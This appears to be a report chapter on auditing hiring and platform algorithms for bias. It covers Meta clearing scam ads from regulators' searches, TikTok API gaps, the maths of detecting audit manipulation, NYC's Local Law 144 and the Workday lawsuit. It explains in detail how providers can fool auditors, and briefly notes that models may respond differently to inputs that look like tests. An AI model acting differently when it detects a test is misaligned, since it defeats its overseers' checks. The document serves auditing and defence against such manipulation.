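Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching it for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to the documents, staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam adverts, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. The aim stated in the documents was to make problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators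 and journalists. By the end, staff had gone four days without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rules. Meta then used the tactic in other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had halved in a year. A former Meta fraud investigator called the clean-up "regulatory theater".

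The regulators' searches stopped being a fair sample, although Stone is right that Meta did not show regulators one set of adverts and users another. Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running, and 300 of them match the regulators' search terms. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators will find none, although 9,700 remain. The regulators could detect this by holding back some search terms until after the clean-up. The same applies to matched pairs, since a provider that has seen the probes can fix the system's answers to them without fixing anything else.

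On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act and called on the company to overhaul how it handles scam adverts, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

### TikTok's research data

*Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) describes collecting TikTok posts by about 400 political parties during the 2024 European elections. TikTok's research API showed far fewer views and shares than the app and website did, and its comment count included the number of people who had saved the video. Darius and his colleagues noticed only because some figures looked wrong when they checked them by hand. They told TikTok, which promised to fix the problem, and by July 2024 the counts nearly matched.

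According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the API searches archived data, and statistics such as views can take up to 10 days to update. This delay could explain low counts for new videos, but TikTok also promised a fix, which suggests that the delay was not the whole problem.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found that other data was missing altogether. They requested data on about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated, and the API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. About 36% of those were deleted or private. The researchers recovered another 18% by repeating the requests, which worked partly because one deleted video in a batch could stop the API from returning the others. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of the original videos, were public but still unavailable through the API. They included adverts and a video by TikTok's chief executive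 with more than 30 million views. Some came from Canadian creators, whom TikTok excludes from the API, according to its documentation.

The researchers sent TikTok their report in advance. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had given no public explanation by the time they published. The researchers said they were not accusing the company of anything.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared data from TikTok's and Meta's research APIs with the posts two simulated accounts saw during elections in Germany and the United States. The APIs left out up to about half of those posts. The accounts mainly followed political content, so the share may differ for other users. *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of tools for collecting TikTok data, still lists as one limitation that the research API does not always match its documentation.

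None of these studies shows that TikTok altered data to deceive researchers. Old data, software faults and narrow rules about what counts as public could produce the same mismatches. A researcher who used only the API would have got the wrong answer whatever the cause.

### How few altered answers can hide a gap

Audit manipulation means giving testers better answers than ordinary users get. Godinot and colleagues worked out the smallest number of answers a provider would have to alter to hide a gap between two groups:

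altered answers ≥ gap to hide × size of the smaller group

If a tester sends 400 probes, 200 for each group, changing one answer moves that group's selection rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Hiding one percentage point of the gap between groups therefore takes at least two altered answers. If the smaller group has only 40 probes, one altered answer can move the gap by 2.5 points. Testers should therefore keep the groups equal in size, which matched pairs do automatically.

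To detect alterations, a tester can plant *verification queries*, probes whose true answers they already know from another source. For example, volunteers might have submitted the same applications through their own accounts. If *n* is the total number of probes, *m* the number of altered answers, *k* the number of verification queries, and *q* the chance that the provider can't tell a verification query from the others, then

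chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

If 2 of 400 answers are altered and the provider can't recognise any verification queries (*q* = 1), each verification query has a 0.5% chance of checking an altered answer. The chance that all 50 queries miss both altered answers is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, so the chance of detection is about 22%. Larger alterations are much easier to catch.

| Gap hidden | Altered answers out of 400 | Detected with 50 verification queries | Detected with 100 |
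|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 5 points | 10 | 72% | 92% |
| 10 points | 20 | 92% | 99% |

Sending more ordinary probes doesn't improve these odds. With 800 probes, hiding one percentage point takes 4 altered answers instead of 2, but that is still 0.5% of all answers. Only more verification queries help, and the tester has to know the true answer to each one.

The formula also assumes that an honest provider's system always gives the same answer to the same probe, but many systems don't. In the comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, when the same question was run twice through an API, one answer was right and the other wrong about 3% of the time. At that rate, an honest provider would produce one or two mismatches among 50 verification queries, so a single mismatch doesn't show dishonesty. The tester should first measure how often answers change between two runs by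 the same route, then check whether the verification queries show clearly more mismatches than that. If the system is unstable, a hidden gap of one point is almost impossible to detect this way.

### Why one channel is not enough

Suppose a provider builds a second model that treats everyone equally and uses it only to answer testers. Its answers will be consistent with one another, so they won't look suspicious. Sending more probes would only confirm that the second model is fair.

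Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues use this argument in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* to show that answers from a channel the provider controls can't be verified through that channel alone. They propose comparing some of those answers with answers from a source that the provider doesn't control, or at least can't tailor to the tester. The obvious candidate is the product that ordinary users see.

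The two sources don't have to match perfectly. The API might have a field for gender, for example, while the public website accepts only a résumé, so the tester has to guess gender from the first name. In the simulation, a simple rule based on the last letter of French names was right 94.2% of the time. Even with an honest provider, wrong guesses would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 cross-checks. The tester calculates the most mismatches that chance could plausibly produce, here about 12, and treats a higher number as a sign of manipulation.

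The simulated provider predicted people's incomes and gave women favourable results only 24% as often as men. To appear to meet the four-fifths rule, it had to change about 32% of women's unfavourable results. The tester had 750 queries in total and detected the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks. The paper's formula gives a detection rate close to 100% if the provider alters 32% of all the answers checked. The reported rate may be lower because this provider left men's results alone. With about 340 cross-checks, the reported rate rose to 100%, but using more queries for cross-checks leaves fewer for measuring the gap between women's and men's results.

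The tester must estimate the normal number of mismatches without the provider's help. If the provider persuades the tester that the two sources normally disagree a third of the time, 43 mismatches out of 127 will look ordinary, although an honest provider would produce about 7.

An API and a chat window also differ for ordinary reasons, so a discrimination test should compare the gaps between groups as well as the individual answers. If the gap is 1 point through the API and 6 points among users, and chance is unlikely to account for the difference, the provider should explain it. Volunteers' real accounts are a better second source than new accounts, which the provider might recognise as test accounts. Real accounts also help because models may respond differently to inputs that look like tests, even if nobody at the company intends it.

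Other testers can also serve as sources, but some may have ties to the provider. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, studied groups of testers who keep their probes private and share only their counts. In one experiment, 20 honest testers examined a model that flags toxic comments, whose true gap between comments about two religions was 23 points. Two dishonest testers made the model look fair by sending invented counts.

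Their defence requires every tester to report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each, and gives less weight to testers whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the testers were dishonest, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair. The defence assumes that dishonest testers don't coordinate and that the provider answers testers as it answers ordinary users, so it doesn't protect against a provider that gives testers altered answers.

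### Using answers the provider doesn't know

A tester who has no second source can sometimes use knowledge of the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider a tester who knows the correct answers to a private set of cases. The tester estimates how accurate an honest model should be, perhaps by training a few models. A provider that alters many answers to close a gap will probably make more errors than an honest model would.

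The set has to stay private, because a provider that knows it can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to look honest. The researchers found that even with a private set, simulated providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points before the check exposed them. Their tests used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, with up to 5,000 cases per test. The gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the tester added cases in only one of the four set-ups, where the task was to tell whether somebody was smiling.

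The difference comes from how hard the task is. Good models give nearly the same answers about who is smiling, so even a few extra errors look odd. If unaltered models on a harder task got anywhere from 10% to 15% of answers wrong, a provider whose model got 10% wrong could alter another 5% of its answers and stay within the normal range. With two groups of equal size, that would be enough to hide a 10-point gap between them. Hiring is probably closer to this case, because even experienced recruiters disagree about who is qualified.

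This check is especially weak for matched pairs. Both members of a pair have the same qualifications, so the correct decision is the same for both, and if the decisions differ, one of them is wrong. A provider that makes the decisions equal could therefore also make them more accurate, and the check would show nothing unusual.

### Hiding the test cases among others

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop the provider from learning which cases count. It works in three steps.

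1. The tester and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider's system answers all of them. The provider then sends the tester a digital fingerprint of the full list of answers, so that it can't change them later without the tester noticing.
3. The tester looks up the answers to a secret random sample, using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

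The method doesn't require the provider to change its model or reveal more answers than in an ordinary test. Looking up an answer in a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of a second. But the provider must agree to take part, so the method suits regulators with legal powers better than outsiders.

The researchers calculated what would happen if a provider tried to hide half of its gap. The tester had 50 verification queries, and the provider recognised one in five of them. The candidate set was twice as large as the sample.

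| Task and groups | Altered answers, ordinary test | Altered answers, hidden sample | Detected, ordinary test | Detected, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection improves because the provider doesn't know which cases the tester will draw, so to be safe it has to close more of the gap than if it knew. In the calculation, it closes the whole gap instead of half, and does so across twice as many cases. The hate-speech result stays poor because the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

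These improvements are probably overstated. The proof shows that altering that many answers would be enough for the provider to pass with the chosen probability, but fewer might also be enough. For COMPAS, an ordinary estimate of sampling error suggests that about 95 altered answers could be enough, in which case the tester would detect the manipulation about 75% of the time.

The provider can also alter its answers for the entire candidate set, because it knows what the set contains. Verification queries are still the only protection against that. If the candidates don't resemble real users, a fair result on them is only weak evidence that the product treats its users fairly.

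### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A provider could publish a fingerprint of its model, then prove that this exact model produced each answer, while keeping the weights secret. The tester would not have to take the provider's word for this. But the provider has to build the proofs into its system and pay for the extra computing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods were intrusive and technically restrictive, and had not yet been adopted.

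If a proof covers only the tester's queries, the provider could still commit to a fair model and serve users another one. Users would also need proofs to check that their answers came from the model with the same fingerprint. Godinot and colleagues cite a system that comes closer by certifying fairness on the data a model receives while in use.

Another option is to run the model on encrypted inputs, so that the provider can't read the tester's probes and therefore can't treat them differently. This removes the need for an agreed set of candidates, but it is slow and often requires changes to the model. The provider could also use secure hardware, in which a protected area of a chip runs the model and signs a statement of which program it ran. The tester then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to install the hardware.

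## Reporting results and getting them acted on

According to Kun, accountability requires somebody who can ask an organisation for information, discuss the answer, and impose a penalty if necessary. Outside testers can gather information without a provider's help, but they can rarely penalise anyone, so an accurate test can still change nothing. They depend on customers, journalists, regulators and courts to impose penalties, and these groups did not watch the test and can judge it only from the published report.

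### What readers need in order to check a test

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues shows most of what a report should state.

| What to state | In the hiring audit |
|---|---|
| System and dates | 14 named models with release dates; the methods section does not give the dates of the tests |
| Access route | APIs sold by three companies; the methods section does not say which company ran which model |
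| Probes | 24,024 matched pairs, based on 6,006 job adverts |
| Settings | The full instructions, temperature zero, private reasoning off |
| Exclusions | Adverts with missing fields, and replies containing neither "yes" nor "no" |
| Group definitions | Names from two published lists of distinctively Black and white names |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals that allow for several pairs sharing an advert |

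Missing details matter because providers and sellers can change or replace a model without notice. A report should also count refusals and other exclusions separately for each group.

The report's main claim should go no further than the test did. Gao and colleagues say they document "a reversal in the direction of algorithmic hiring bias across model generations". A more accurate version would be:

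All the models in the test judged invented candidates for entry-level US jobs, without a job description. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, passed candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). Of 13 later models, nine favoured candidates with Black names and four showed no clear gap.

The original sentence generalizes from one model to a whole generation of models, and from answers to one set of instructions to hiring bias in general. The corrected version is duller and a journalist will probably shorten it, so testers should write a short, accurate version themselves, such as "In a test with invented applicants, none of 13 newer AI models favoured white names."

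### Telling the provider first

Testers usually send their results to the provider before publishing, and the provider may spot a mistake in them or fix the problem. About two months before publication, Gender Shades contacted the companies it had tested.

The notice should describe the finding, include enough probes to reproduce it, and give a publication date. Testers should save all their evidence before sending the notice, in case the system changes soon afterwards. They should also hold back some matched pairs so that they can check any fix the provider announces.

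Testers can set companies a deadline before publishing, as security researchers do. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, partly because publishing earlier could help attackers. A few weeks is probably enough for most discrimination findings, because a biased screening model gives attackers little to exploit and applicants keep losing interviews while the tester waits. On a platform with a million applicants a year from the disadvantaged group, a gap of 1 percentage point in interview rates means that about 2,500 of them lose an interview every 90 days.

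The provider should have a right of reply but not a veto. The tester should correct any errors the provider points out, publish its response or a fair summary, and say whether the system has changed since the test.

A notice to one company does not reach others with the same problem. If 50 employers use the same model to screen applicants, a tester who finds a flaw in one employer's tool may not know who the other 49 are. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report in which testers would give the system's version, how to reproduce the behaviour, and whom it could harm. Providers would run programmes to receive these reports and protect the people who send them, and a central body would pass each report to everyone affected. The paper's definition of a flaw covers harmful behaviour in general as well as security holes.

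Companies and governments have adopted only parts of this. HackerOne's safe-harbour text of January 2026 addresses the protection of testers. California's SB 53 requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models, but its definition covers catastrophic dangers rather than discrimination. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to report serious incidents. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) notes that the deadline for complying with the high-risk rules has moved to 2 December 2027. No central body for bias reports seems to exist yet, so testers still have to write to each company separately.

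### Does naming companies make them improve?

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini studied the effect of publicity. In August 2018, they used the same photographs as Gender Shades to re-test the three companies it had named that February. They also tested two it had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for all faces, August 2018 |
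|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs it collected itself. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%, which shows why it is worth having an outsider check a company's claim to have fixed a problem.

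Amazon objected to the study in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud-computing business, said the researchers had tested face *analysis*, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that this does not measure the accuracy of face *recognition*, which identifies people. He also said that they had used an outdated version of the product, and that Amazon had tested a newer one and found no significant difference between ethnic groups.

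Buolamwini replied that Amazon was selling the tested version at the time, and that large errors in one kind of face software are a reason to check the other kind. She also asked Amazon to let outsiders test its claims. The study could not show how often police would get a false match, as Amazon said, but Amazon's objections did not undermine the finding about the product it was selling in August 2018.

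It is harder to say whether publicity caused the improvement. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, and in 2018 all three did better than either unnamed company. Amazon, one of the unnamed companies, still had an error rate in 2018 close to those IBM and Face++ had a year earlier, so industry-wide progress alone had not fixed the problem.

However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% that year, it would have fallen by 19 points without any publicity, about as much as Microsoft's. The comparison group also had only two companies, and the named companies weren't chosen at random. IBM released its improved version around the time Gender Shades appeared, so it must have started work earlier, perhaps because of the private notice. The named companies also knew which kinds of photographs they had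 failed on, and may have improved more on those than on darker-skinned faces in general.

Publicity probably contributed, but the design can't show how much. A stronger study would test all the companies at the start, publicly name a random half, and re-test them all with new photographs. Timing can sometimes be evidence too. Instacart ended its price tests 13 days after volunteers exposed them, so publicity very likely played a part.

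### New York City's compulsory audits

Publicity works best on products that outsiders can test. New York City tried to extend it to hiring tools that outsiders can't test. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion to pay for an independent audit of the tool every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

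The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would comply.

Few employers published audit reports. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found reports from 18. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

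The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that tells recruiters to treat a score as one factor among several can conclude that it is exempt.

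Employers also have a reason not to publish. A ratio that suggests discrimination could invite a lawsuit, whereas the fine for breaking the law is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though fines can build up daily. As with voluntary testing platforms, the employers that publish are probably those whose results show the least sign of discrimination.

The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had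 found one.

The department had told the city council that it received few complaints and preferred to educate employers. Few complaints are weak evidence that employers are complying, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them (summary of the comptroller's findings, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

The city promised improvements after the review. By November 2026 the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division, and its commissioner had made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But no penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public yet.

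### Why the published ratios are weak evidence

Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios they collected were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, so either figure could mislead if quoted alone.

The bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 500 Black applicants. The rates are 40% and 36%, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Now suppose another 200 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black. If the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 26% (180 / 700) and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the Black selection rate would be 54% (380 / 700), higher than the white rate.

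Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of range for the published audits. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where the audit gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation is deliberately extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, about 67 of the 200 would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.79.

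Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the missing applicants the tool selected. If it selected 70 of the 200, at most 130 of them could be rejected Black applicants. With the white rate unchanged, the lowest possible ratio would then rise from 0.64 to 0.71.

The law also lets employers choose data that barely reflects their own hiring. An auditor may pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to share some results. If there is too little real data, auditors may use invented data. One audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats applicants.

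For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews far fewer than half of applicants. For example, in two groups of equal size, 52% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants might score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 13% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants, the more relevant ratio, that of interview rates, is 0.54.

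Some companies still made broad claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Some employers had replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address, leaving no record of any change. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city collect every audit in one public place and require employers to keep old ones online.

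### Evidence about a model and evidence about applicants

Matched pairs can show that a model treats two names differently, but not that an employer rejected anyone as a result. The employer may have switched the feature off, set a different threshold, or ignored the scores. Records of real applicants show who was rejected, but often not why.

Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, covering 2017 to 2022. Staff chose search terms, software returned matching candidates, and staff then picked a shortlist for the employer. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men. A test of the software alone would have missed the effect of the staff's choices. However, the records did not include candidates' qualifications, and the supplier did not reveal how its matching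 worked, so the audit could not separate the effects of the software, the staff, and differences between candidates.

Evidence from human testers and from tests of software can both be useful in court. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester who was falsely told that no flats were available could sue, even though she had never intended to rent one. An invented résumé doesn't belong to a real person who could sue in the same way, so tests of software are more likely to support the claims of real applicants.

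Regulators can use outside tests to decide whom to investigate, then demand internal records that testers can't get. Under California rules in force since October 2025, an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim, and employers must keep records from automated hiring systems for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's increasingly complex rules for employers.

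### The Workday case

The main American test of these questions is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, while its customers decide whom to reject.

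Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of employers that had handed part of their hiring to its software, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In 2026 she also ruled that the federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to HR Dive and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

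In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The order lists what they must eventually prove:

- a significant disparity that harms a protected group
- the specific practice they are challenging
- a causal link between the practice and the disparity

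A long run of rejections proves none of these by itself. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. With so many people applying, some would have such a run by chance, and applicants with weaker qualifications would have one more often.

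Tests of other models can't show whether Workday's tools discriminate either. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. But several of the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from such colleges. That result doesn't show that Workday's tools are fair, just as a bias against Morehouse in those models would not have shown that Workday's tools discriminate.

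More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them also represent classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data did not include it.

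Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is relevant, but weak if it rests only on the plaintiffs' own accounts. The two groups of employers and their jobs may differ. Most applications also fail anyway, so few applicants would notice if a feature cut their chance of an offer from 8% to 6%.

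A matched test could provide some of the missing evidence. If the court gave an expert access to the software, the expert could submit pairs of applications that differ only in details that suggest age, such as graduation year, and compare the ratings. A clear gap would be good evidence that age-related details affected the ratings in the version tested. Only records from Workday and its customers could show which of the 15,000 applicants the software had rated and whether employers acted on the ratings.

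The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. It will hear both sides on the class and age-group requests on 9 March 2027.
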